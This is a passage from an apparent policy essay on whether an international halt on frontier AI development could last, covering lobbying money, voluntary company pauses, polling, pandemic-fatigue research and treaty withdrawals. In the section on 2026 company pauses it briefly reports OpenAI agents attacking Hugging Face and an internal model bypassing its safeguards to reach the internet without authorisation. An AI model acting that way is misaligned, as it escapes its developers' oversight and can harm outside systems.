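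Some of the winners may not vote as the donors hoped. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who later supported state AI regulations that its funders oppose. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would be much more frightened of voters than of pro-AI spending. That seems a fair reading of the November results, though the Bores race suggests that money has more influence in a primary, where fewer people vote.

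The side that wanted more regulation spent more in these elections, which appears to contradict Olson, but much of its money came from an AI company whose chief executive rejects a pause. The networks disagreed about how to regulate AI development, and neither campaigned for a global halt. A proposal to stop development would threaten the industry far more than a state transparency law does, and Public First's largest known donor might then change sides.

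The industry could also afford to spend much more. Elon Musk, whose companies develop AI among other things, put more than $445 million into the election, about eight times what Leading the Future spent. Leading the Future plans to continue in 2028, and Guardrails Alliance, founded to counter it, plans to oppose industry-backed candidates, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

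### The company pauses of 2026

AI companies have also promised to pause, and sometimes paused, without any law requiring it. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it removed the pledge in February 2026. On 1 June it filed confidentially to list its shares. Three days later it published a report recommending that the world keep the option to slow or pause frontier development, as itbb recounts in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary by Tech Trenches, Anthropic offered to slow down only if every rival did the same.

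OpenAI twice paused some of its work after security failures. In August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman said OpenAI had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive.

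In September, an internal OpenAI model bypassed its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, Business Standard reports. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. In their November statement, Altman and Brockman wrote that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but they did not say how long it lasted or what ended it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed that the whole industry slow down together, first by putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, then by coordinating labs in democratic countries, and eventually by bringing in China. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him, but Trump and the Chinese government did not. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic would admit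 evaluators on its own but take the other steps only with the rest of the industry.

Anthropic did make one further concession on its own. On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Amodei published a second essay on pacing, announcing that the company had delayed pretraining (the first and most expensive stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

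The delay set Anthropic back, but only to a limited extent. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to security and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller-scale research continued. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic had released two new models on 9 November, though it was holding back some newer ones from general release until it could better detect misuse. Outsiders cannot verify the delay, because only Anthropic knew when it had originally planned to start.

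Investors did not obviously object. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but MSCI, a company that compiles stock indexes, was adding them to its global indexes at that day's close, so index funds had to buy the shares regardless of the delay.

These pauses show that a leading AI company can stop part of its work for a few weeks without a collapse in its business. They are poor evidence on whether a binding halt would last, and they could mislead in either direction. When a company pauses alone, its rivals continue. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of news and commentary. A binding halt would stop Google too, so Anthropic would have less reason to fear falling behind. But the voluntary pauses were short and partial, and the companies could resume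 when they chose. An open-ended halt would cost them much more, and governments would decide when it ended.

The pauses are more useful as a warning about exemptions. Anthropic exempts safety and security research from its 14-day rule and decides for itself which research qualifies. The same experiment can often make a model both safer and more useful, so a company under a binding halt would have good reason to label as much of its work as possible as safety research. Inspectors would need enough expertise to challenge those labels.

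### Why some companies want binding rules

Companies have a collective-action problem of their own. Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints, Yeni Şafak reports. It also warned that a serious accident with any company's AI could bring sweeping regulation that would hurt its business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Each company therefore benefits when the others are careful but can fall behind by being careful itself. Olson thought large groups usually need compulsion to overcome such problems. A law that binds every developer would provide it.

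OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested an agreed limit on how fast AI capability could grow each year. Altman and Brockman now propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, with those limits rising as safety methods improve. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, so that more cautious companies would not fall behind. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal does not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

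Amodei would rely on legislation. His second essay proposes risk assessments, mandatory testing, evaluators inside companies and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build its successor. A regulator could extend the wait considerably and could block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Bullock agreed with many of these proposals but predicted that Anthropic would continue to oppose strong legislation in practice.

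These proposals would slow development, and Amodei objects to stopping it for three reasons: he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he believes that companies can build it safely. Only the first objection depends on who joins the halt. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi therefore asks him whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. If he would not, Anthropic would still oppose the halt even after a verified agreement with China.

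Some critics suspect that the leading companies want regulation to keep competitors out. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, or shaping rules to serve its own business. Albergotti, in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), judged that the company's leaders were sincere. UA.News reports that the economist Alex Tabarrok is also sceptical of the charge, because capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, while the argument over AI is public.

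Whether a halt survives depends less on the companies' motives than on whether they would profit from it. A halt would preserve the leaders' advantage, protect them from newcomers and spare them the cost of the next training run. That might appeal to Google, which has advertising and cloud computing to fall back on. It would suit Anthropic much less, because nearly all its revenue comes from AI and it has committed to buying a large amount of computing capacity. According to thezvi, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Chipmakers would gain almost nothing from a halt, so the industry would probably be divided, with its suppliers among the most determined opponents.

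Amodei's proposed law could become an open-ended halt. If a regulator had to approve a company's safeguards before training could pass a certain threshold, and never found them good enough, development beyond that threshold would stop for as long as the law remained in force. Companies would then concentrate on persuading the regulator to accept weaker evidence. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think case-by-case regulation would fail anyway, because nobody can reliably predict how dangerous a future model will be. Common Dreams reports that they fear companies would continue dangerous work with an official "stamp of approval".

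## Public patience with a halt

Lobbying is easier when voters aren't paying attention, so whether a halt lasts depends partly on how long the public keeps wanting one. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, but whether they say they want to stop it depends a good deal on the other options in the poll.

### How people answer questions about a pause

Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67 percent of 1,509 American adults surveyed in the summer of 2025 favoured a temporary pause on developing AI that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place". The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 American adults that autumn. Thirty percent thought nobody should ever develop superhuman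 AI, and another 34 percent would allow it only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence and so has an interest in the result, but the combined 64 percent is close to Verasight's figure.

Support was lower in a poll that also mentioned the benefits of continuing. Public First, a British research firm (not the American political network of the same name), ran the poll for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, questioning more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that between 45 and 51 percent chose a pause. Support was lowest in Germany and highest in Britain, according to Digi24's *Panica legată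 de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*.

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely American voters on 10–11 June 2026, offered the same temporary ban against two different alternatives.

| Poll | Choice offered | For stopping | For the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, US, July–August 2025 | Favour or oppose a temporary pause until regulation is stronger | 67% | 16% |
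| Future of Life Institute, US, September–October 2025 | Whether and when anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% (never, or only once safe) | 36% gave other answers |
| Public First, six countries, September 2026 (from Irtafax) | Pause because AI is already good enough, or continue for large benefits | 45–51% | 31–40% |
| AI Policy Institute, US, June 2026 | Ban systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, or have no regulation | 63% | 17% |
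| AI Policy Institute, US, June 2026 | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |

Support for the ban was 42 points lower when the alternative was mandatory standards instead of no regulation. Yet in the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, which is close to the demand in the Statement on Superintelligence. At least 48 percent of the voters surveyed must therefore have agreed with that principle and also preferred standards to a ban.

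This is a serious problem for a halt, because its opponents wouldn't have to defend unregulated AI. They could offer to replace the halt with strict standards, much as Amodei already does when he rejects a pause. On the June figures, they would win by three to one. Those figures come from an opt-in web panel, predate OpenAI's security failures later that summer, and describe people who have never lived under a halt. Even so, the 45-point gap could shrink a lot and strict standards would still lead.

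Other surveys also find more support for slowing down than for stopping. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few of the 2,051 American adults YouGov surveyed that September wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China and expected AI to bring medical and scientific breakthroughs. Some respondents may have taken "stopping AI" to mean losing the systems they already use, so a halt that left those systems alone might get more support. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes a similar demand for rules rather than bans in nine countries.

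### Priority, cost and the missing Chinese polls

People can agree with a halt without caring much about it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent of 2,140 American adults surveyed in late September 2026 thought AI was developing too quickly, and 8 percent too slowly. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same of promoting innovation (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). But respondents could call as many goals important as they liked.

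How voters rank AI against other problems is a better guide to how they would treat a halt during a recession or a war. GZERO Media (2026) reports that when Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. AI ranked above immigration and energy security, which is high for such a new issue, but nearly two thirds of respondents did not include it among their top concerns.

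People also differ in how much they would give up for caution. In several of the six countries in the September poll, most people would accept falling behind other countries for the sake of safer development, Digi24 reports. But nearly half of Trump's voters said the United States must not fall behind, even if keeping its lead means taking risks, according to Irtafax. A halt that included China would address much of that objection, at least until Americans began to suspect China of cheating.

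None of these polls on a pause included China, and the evidence on Chinese opinion is only about AI in general. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of survey research, finds that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than Americans and Britons are. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled. A halt might therefore begin with less public enthusiasm in China than in the United States, though Chinese leaders don't have to win competitive elections to maintain the halt.

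### Why support might fade

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described the "issue-attention cycle". At first only experts worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that they can solve the problem quickly. They then learn how much a solution would cost and how many people profit from the present arrangement. Some get discouraged, some feel threatened and others get bored, until a newer problem replaces it in the headlines. Afterwards the old problem gets only occasional attention, although the laws and agencies created at the height of the alarm usually survive.

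Downs thought the public was most likely to lose interest in a problem when most people don't suffer from it themselves, when its causes also bring large benefits, and when the subject is no longer exciting. Superintelligence fits the first two conditions well, since nobody has suffered from it yet and its precursors are useful. The third is less certain, because AI agents that escape their developers' control make more exciting news than water pollution does. But public alarm about AI can ease even while the technology advances. Gallup (2026) found that American attitudes toward AI improved for two years before they cooled again in 2026.

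A halt could outlast public interest in it. If voters stopped thinking about the halt, legislators would have little reason to spend time repealing it. They would also have little reason to defend the inspectors' budget or question a new exemption, so inattention is a bigger threat to enforcement than to the law itself.

A halt could also lose public support because it succeeds. If it prevents anyone from building a dangerous system, people will live with the restrictions year after year without seeing the disaster they averted, and may come to doubt that the halt was needed. This is sometimes called the preparedness paradox.

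Suppose someone gives even odds that advanced AI is dangerous and thinks that, if it is, unrestrained development has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. After ten years of unrestrained development without a catastrophe, that person should lower the probability of danger from 50 to about 26 percent. If a fully effective halt had been in place for those ten years, the probability should stay at 50 percent, because no catastrophe would have happened whether the danger was real or not. Voters who forget to allow for the halt will wrongly lower their estimates as if development had been unrestrained.

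Some evidence from Covid-19 suggests that support follows visible danger. Researchers in the Netherlands questioned 20,475 people at 12-week intervals between December 2020 and March 2022. According to *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence*, support for most measures rose and fell roughly with the severity of the pandemic. It also followed the strictness of the rules, so people may partly have been endorsing whatever the government was doing. An AI halt would have no equivalent of the daily death count to revive support.

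Opponents of a halt might be able to cite a growing number of deaths that AI could have prevented. Patients with incurable diseases and their families would have a personal reason to ask what a better AI system might have found. Suppose more capable AI would have prevented 10,000 deaths in the first year of a halt, 20,000 in the second, and so on. The total would reach 550,000 after ten years and 2.1 million after twenty. Nobody knows the real figure, but campaigners could still publish an estimate, while supporters of the halt could not identify anyone it had saved.

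Many people already accept the premise of that campaign. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45.4 percent of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology will make life better for the average person, while 34.9 percent agreed that it will make life worse. Slower economic growth would be a weaker grievance, because few people can tell how much richer they would have been without a halt.

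The MIRI draft would weaken the medical argument against a halt by leaving existing models in use and specialised medical systems legal. Researchers could keep using them to find drugs, and each success would suggest that the halt wasn't holding medicine back. But each success would also encourage people to ask what a stronger model could do.

### How well people kept to pandemic rules

The pandemic offers the best measurements of how people behave under long, burdensome restrictions. One group of researchers combined 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries with mobile-phone location data from 124 countries to test whether compliance declined between March and December 2020. They compared each country's first month of restrictions with later months, adjusting for how strict the rules were at the time.

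By the sixth month, people's reported avoidance of gatherings had fallen by 0.68 points on a five-point scale, though by the eighth it had recovered slightly, to 0.54 points below the starting level. The phone data showed a larger change. By the sixth month, people had given up about 44 percent of the extra time they had initially spent at home. Mask wearing, by contrast, had risen by 0.73 points by the sixth month and 0.99 by the eighth, more than tighter mask rules could explain.

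The researchers suspected that people get used to an easy precaution, whereas the burden of staying away from others builds up, but they couldn't establish the cause. Compliance did not fall faster in poor countries than in rich ones, so money alone doesn't explain the decline. It fell more slowly where people trusted one another, perhaps because a sacrifice seems more worthwhile when others are making it too. Trust in institutions made little difference.

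Psychologists disagree about how common pandemic fatigue, a gradual loss of motivation to follow the rules, was. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* draws on surveys of 34,582 people in Denmark and Germany, in which those with more fatigue reported following the rules less. In an experiment with 1,584 participants, increasing fatigue also made people less willing to comply. But Taylor, Rachor and Asmundson (2022), in *Who develops pandemic fatigue?*, found that only 8 percent of 5,812 American and Canadian adults said their distancing had progressively declined over the previous year. People may not remember or admit such a decline, so the phone data are better evidence of how much behaviour changed.

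An AI halt would barely change most people's daily behaviour. They could go to work, see their families and use the same chatbot as before. The burden of complying would fall on the companies, so the fall in social distancing is a poor guide to how a halt would fare. For an ordinary voter, a halt would be more like a mask rule, or even easier, and the mask figures suggest that people can grow more attached to such a rule.

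Studies of support for pandemic rules are more relevant than studies of obedience to them, and less encouraging. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* describes a German experiment in which people's acceptance of a lockdown depended mostly on how long it would last and not much on how extensive it was. In Britain, people kept supporting the measures during the first year, but less strongly. If the German result carried over to AI, a halt would lose more support by leaving its end date open than by widening its scope. It may well not carry over, because a month of lockdown is a far greater burden than a month without a new AI model.

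### Why support might last

Fear of unemployment could keep a halt popular even among people who don't worry about extinction. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 percent eleven months earlier. At about the same time, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 41 percent of employed Americans worried about losing work to AI.

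The halt might disappoint these people. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said after the September poll that his main worry about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks, according to the Los Angeles Times. The MIRI draft explicitly leaves self-driving vehicles legal, and employers could keep finding new uses for existing chatbots. If unemployment rose anyway, some workers would want a stricter halt and others would conclude that the existing one had been pointless.

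New accidents could also renew support. People would still be running today's models, so some danger would remain visible, contrary to what the preparedness paradox assumes. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared after a week of prominent warnings in September 2026, which suggests that such news can affect opinion quickly. An accident would not always help the halt's supporters, since opponents could blame poor enforcement or argue that stronger AI would have prevented it.

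People also tend to prefer whatever arrangement they already have. In experiments the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser ran in the 1980s, more people chose an option when it was presented as the status quo. After a ten-year halt, resuming development would sound like the radical proposal. A temporary stop can become permanent in this way, as Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium did in 2011. Public revulsion has helped keep human cloning illegal, but few people are likely to feel that way about software they use every day.

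### Polling trends to watch

Once a halt began, pollsters could repeat the AI Policy Institute's question every year, asking whether people would rather keep the halt or replace it with mandatory standards. The share choosing standards would rise if patience was running out, even if people's estimates of the danger stayed the same, and would level off or fall if people were getting used to the halt.

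If support for the halt declined, polling people on how dangerous they thought AI was, and whether it was among their main concerns, would help explain why. Under the preparedness paradox, people would first come to think AI was less dangerous, and then support would fall. Under Downs's cycle, they could still call AI dangerous while fewer of them listed it among their main concerns. Support that jumped after each accident and fell back within months would also fit Downs's cycle. A growing belief that the halt was delaying medical treatments, especially among former supporters, would suggest instead that support fell because the halt's drawbacks were growing.

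Age is worth following because polls conflict on whether younger or older people worry more about AI. The AI Policy Institute found that 41 percent of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73 percent of those aged 65 and over. The Los Angeles Times reports that in the September poll Labow describes, people under 30 were more worried than people over 60. The questions differed, so both results could be right. Young people who stay worried as they age could replace older supporters of a halt, but support would shrink with each generation if young people mostly see AI as useful.

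Few surveys have tracked public opinion on AI over a long period so far. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats the same core questions in each wave, but its first two waves were only a few months apart. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* found that in 2023, 72 percent of Americans preferred to slow AI development and 8 percent preferred to speed it up. The 64 percent who called development too fast in September 2026 were answering a different question, so the lower figure isn't evidence of fading concern.

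Small changes in support would also be hard to detect. With about 1,000 people in each poll, the difference between two results has a margin of error of roughly 4.4 percentage points. If support fell by one point a year, comparing two such polls might not show the decline clearly for more than four years.

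## Changes of leadership

A new president or general secretary who disliked a halt could end it, even if public support had held steady for twenty years. A leader who signs a halt would look unreliable if they abandoned it. A successor made no such promise and may have won office by attacking the deal. The successor also answers to different supporters. A president who owed their election to technology investors would hear a very different account of the treaty from one who owed it to workers afraid for their jobs.

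The new leader may also judge the risk differently. The case for a halt depends on a judgement about systems nobody has built, so an intelligence briefing can't settle it. A president might sign after a frightening accident, but a successor taking over eight years later would see the accident as a past event while dealing with the halt's current drawbacks.

### What a president can undo alone

An American promise to stop AI development could take several legal forms. A treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators voting. Congress could instead approve an agreement by ordinary majorities in both houses, or a president could make an executive agreement alone, within existing powers. A political declaration creates no legal obligation. President Obama treated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a political commitment. During the negotiations, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders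 that the next president could revoke the deal "with the stroke of a pen". President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018.

The Constitution sets out how the United States enters a treaty but not how it leaves one. When President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater sued him, and in 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding who had the power to end a treaty. Presidents have since acted as if they have it. In 2020 the Trump administration left the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory to observe their armed forces, without giving Congress the 120 days' notice that a statute required. Its lawyers argued that the requirement was unconstitutional.

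In December 2023, Congress passed a law that forbids the president to leave NATO without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Congress could set the same condition for leaving a halt, but no court has tested it, and a president determined to leave might win in court.

Ratification would therefore help a halt mainly in other ways. A two-thirds Senate vote is hard to win without both parties, so the next president would probably come from a party that had voted for the treaty. Congress would also probably have to pass a law to make the halt binding on American companies, and that law would stay in force after a president left the treaty. It would protect the halt only partly, because the same president would control the inspectors and prosecutors. If the domestic rules were only agency regulations, a president could order the agency to rewrite them, as Trump did in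 2025 with the ban on supersonic flight over land.

The consequences of leaving are a separate question from whether a president can leave. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted more than 1,500 exits from multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004, so leaving is fairly ordinary, though he warned that it can discredit an agreement among other states. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) add in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* that leaving damages a country's reputation for keeping commitments, among investors as well as governments. A leader who expects to control the most powerful technology in history might consider that damage minor.

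### What studies of new leaders have found

Political scientists have tested whether new leaders break their predecessors' commitments, mostly by looking at military alliances. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) studied alliances between pairs of states from 1919 to 2001. They checked whether states broke alliances before the scheduled end when a new leader came to power with the backing of different domestic groups from the predecessor's. Such changes were associated with early exits in non-democracies but not in democracies.

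*Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes, 2022) found a similar pattern in alliances, economic sanctions and votes in the UN General Assembly. In trade, however, democracies were also more likely to change course when a leader with different supporters took over. That exception matters because a halt would resemble trade policy more than an alliance, since it would help some domestic industries and hurt others.

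The alliance results suggest that China would be more likely than the United States to leave a halt after a change of leader, if the new leader relied on different supporters. But a Chinese successor chosen by the same party might rely on much the same groups. The alliance data also end in 2001, before several of the American withdrawals that make people worry that a halt wouldn't last.

Other states can punish the leader responsible for a broken promise. McGillivray and Smith, in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* (2000), modelled this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two states would both gain from cooperating but each does better by cheating. In their example, each state gets 3 a round if both cooperate and 2 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If one act of cheating would end cooperation for good, a state that cheats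 gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round. It therefore cooperates only if it values the next round at least half as much as the present one.

McGillivray and Smith then changed the penalty so that other states refuse to cooperate with a leader who cheated but start afresh with the next one. Citizens can therefore restore cooperation by removing the cheat, and will do so if removal is easy enough. A leader must then weigh the gain from cheating against the loss of office. If *T* is the payoff for cheating alone, *R* the payoff for mutual cooperation and *v* the value of a round in office, the leader cooperates when the weight placed on the next round is at least (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *R* + *v*). With *v* set at 3, that threshold is a quarter instead of a half, so even a fairly impatient leader keeps the agreement.

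The model predicts less trust where leaders are hard to remove, and that relations can recover when such a leader leaves office. After the Gulf War, the Gulf states cut off Jordan because King Hussein had not enforced sanctions on Iraq. When he died in 1999, they quickly offered his son and successor money and trade, although Jordan's policies hardly changed. McGillivray and Smith (2004), in *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States*, found the same pattern more widely. A change of leader in an autocracy tended to reduce trade with its partners, or to revive it if relations had been bad, while trade between democracies continued much as before.

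A halt would strain this mechanism badly. The model assumes that all citizens want the agreement to continue, so it includes no way to deter a president whom voters elected to leave it. A leader in a final term also has little time in office left to lose. An extension of the model, *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* (2005), also relies on punishing leaders who are seen cheating, which would not deter a training run that stays secret. The worst problem is that the mechanism gives each new leader a fresh start. Jordan's neighbours lost little by forgiving a new king, but a forbidden model would still exist after the president who trained it was removed.

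### How often countries leave, and why

von Borzyskowski and Vabulas have also counted withdrawals from international organisations, by which they mean bodies with a founding treaty, at least three members and their own secretariat. A halt run by the institutions in the MIRI draft would probably qualify once a third country joined. Searching mainly through news archives, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across the world, with no recent rise. Nationalist and populist governments did not leave at a consistently higher rate. Countries were more likely to leave when their preferences had drifted away from those of other members or when they were losing power, since a declining country can expect a weaker bargaining position later.

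Their view on whether exits spread has changed somewhat. In 2019, using data on about 200 withdrawals since 1945, they listed contagion among the main factors. With the larger dataset, they conclude that contagion is not the norm, though an organisation is more likely to die after a founding member leaves. That exception is the relevant one for a halt led by two founders.

The American record is less reassuring than its low exit rate suggests. In a guide for Good Authority, a political science site, the two researchers report that the United States had left 18 such organisations before 2026. If it belonged to 50 of them on average between 1919 and 2025 (it now belongs to about 90), it left at a rate of roughly 0.3 percent per membership per year. At that rate, a halt would have a good chance of lasting twenty years. But few of those organisations stopped Americans from doing anything very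 profitable, as a halt would. The dataset also leaves out executive agreements and treaties without a secretariat, so it misses some of the best-known American exits.

Most threats to leave are never carried out, about 90 percent of them by some calculations. Governments often make them to get better terms. In 2018 Trump threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs for the United States and stayed. A new president could likewise threaten to leave a halt unless the other members accepted a higher compute threshold or an exemption for military research. They would be tempted to agree, because losing the United States would be worse. A change of leadership might therefore weaken a halt through concessions, even if no country withdrew.

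Half of the countries that withdraw later return. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, under President Reagan and returned in 2003, left again in 2018 and returned in 2023, and is due to leave for a third time on 31 December 2026. Such returns would be less reassuring for a halt, because a country that left for four years would have time for eight consecutive training runs of the length that Fithian estimates for GPT-6 Astra.

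### Paris and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Paris Agreement on climate change shows how quickly a new president can reverse a predecessor's decision. Obama joined it in September 2016 without a Senate vote, and it came into force that November. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave. No party could give notice of withdrawal until the agreement had been in force for three years, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice, so the United States left on 4 November 2020, the day after the election Trump lost. Biden began rejoining on his first day in office, and the United States was a member again after an absence of 107 days. Trump ordered a second exit on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and it took effect a year later.

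The Paris Agreement's long withdrawal period kept the United States legally in the agreement for nearly all of Trump's first term, but he announced early in that term that his government would stop carrying out its commitments. A halt with a similar delay would have the same weakness, although inspectors might keep their right to visit American data centres until the withdrawal took effect.

Trump has since made it harder for the United States to rejoin the Paris Agreement again. In January 2026 he announced that the country would leave 66 international bodies, including the UN climate convention of 1992, as the political scientist Brian Greenhill points out in an interview with Clary. Only members of the convention can belong to the agreement. The Senate approved the convention in 1992, and lawyers disagree about whether a future president could rejoin it without another two-thirds vote.

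Even so, the agreement survived, and Finke notes that no other party has left. Countries could keep cutting emissions without the United States, and a few years of extra American emissions do not make everyone else's cuts pointless.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty was more like an AI halt. Each of its two parties accepted limits because the other did, and the limits covered future missile defences as well as existing ones. Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in May 1972, and the Senate approved it by 88 votes to 2.

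The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty outlasted at least one president who would probably never have signed it. Reagan wanted missile defences in space, and in 1985 his administration announced a new reading of the treaty that would have allowed tests of them. Congress refused to pay for tests that broke the traditional reading, and President Clinton formally restored that reading in 1993. Reagan stayed in the treaty while trying to reinterpret away its limits, and a president opposed to an AI halt could try the same with its definitions.

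George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and it left six months later, thirty years after signing. The treaty allowed a party to leave if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Finke quotes Bush as saying that the treaty made it harder for the government to protect Americans from missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states. Bush also argued that the world had changed since the Soviet Union collapsed. Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued over the withdrawal, and a judge dismissed the case.

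The United States suffered little immediate harm from leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Russian President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake, but he and Bush signed a new treaty on nuclear warheads in May 2002, before the withdrawal took effect. In 2018, nine years after Bush left office, Putin cited the withdrawal to justify new Russian nuclear weapons.

The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years and the American commitment to the Paris Agreement lasted seven months, probably more because of the treaty's wide support than because of the Senate vote. Both parties backed the treaty in 1972, while Paris divided them from the start. The Senate vote did not stop Bush from withdrawing, which he could do without anyone's permission. The treaty also lost much of its value to the United States when its rival weakened. A halt could likewise lose its value to American leaders if China fell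 so far behind that they no longer feared a race.

### Five changes in twenty years

The United States would hold five presidential elections and ten congressional elections in the first twenty years of a halt that began in January 2029. Not every presidential election changes the president. Between Eisenhower's inauguration in 1953 and Trump's second in 2025, the presidency changed hands 13 times, an average of between three and four changes every twenty years.

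China changes leaders less often and less predictably. The Communist Party has had only two new general secretaries since Jiang Zemin took over in 1989, and in 2018 China abolished the two-term limit for its president. But Xi Jinping is 73 and would be 95 by January 2049. One succession is very likely during a twenty-year halt, and a second is quite possible, especially if the next leader is already old on taking office.

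Five changes in all is therefore a reasonable guess. If each brought an independent 10 percent chance that the new leader would leave the halt, the chance of at least one exit would be 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 percent. This is equivalent to a yearly risk of about 2.6 percent, not counting other ways a halt could fail. The total would be 23 percent with a 5 percent chance at each change, and 67 percent with a 20 percent chance. To keep the total below 10 percent, the chance at each change could be no higher than about 2 percent.

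The 10 percent figure is an assumption, but the ABM Treaty offers a rough check. Between the treaty's signature and George W. Bush's notice of withdrawal, the United States changed presidents six times, and the Soviet Union and then Russia changed leaders five times. The treaty survived the first ten changes and ended after the eleventh, a rate of 9 percent per change. For the Paris Agreement, two of the three changes of U.S. president since 2016 led to an exit. These treaties are not a random sample, since both are famous partly because the United States left them.

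The risk would also differ from one change to another. A president who takes over from a political ally has little reason to leave the halt, so most of the danger would come when the presidency passed to an opponent of it. This unevenness has a fairly small effect on the total risk. If two of the five changes carried a 25 percent risk and the other three none, the chance of an exit would be 44 percent. Uncertainty about how risky a typical change would be matters more. If it were equally likely that every change carried no risk or that every change carried a 20 percent risk, the chance of an exit would be 34 percent, and each change the halt survived would be some evidence that the changes carried no risk.

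### Leaders who might want a halt

Neither government supported a halt in late 2026. Trump had rejected international control of AI in September, and Bessent repeated in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead. The administration was still willing to restrain a company when it saw a specific danger. Muhammad Amir reports in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* (Australian Institute of International Affairs, 2026) that the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June.

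China has shown more interest than the United States in international institutions for AI, and in 2025 it proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. But its government also wants AI used throughout the economy, and it did not endorse Amodei's proposal to slow frontier AI development, which asks for much less than a halt. Amir doubts that China would pause while American companies were ahead, or that the United States would accept a freeze it couldn't verify. These are his own judgements, but they fit how both governments have behaved.

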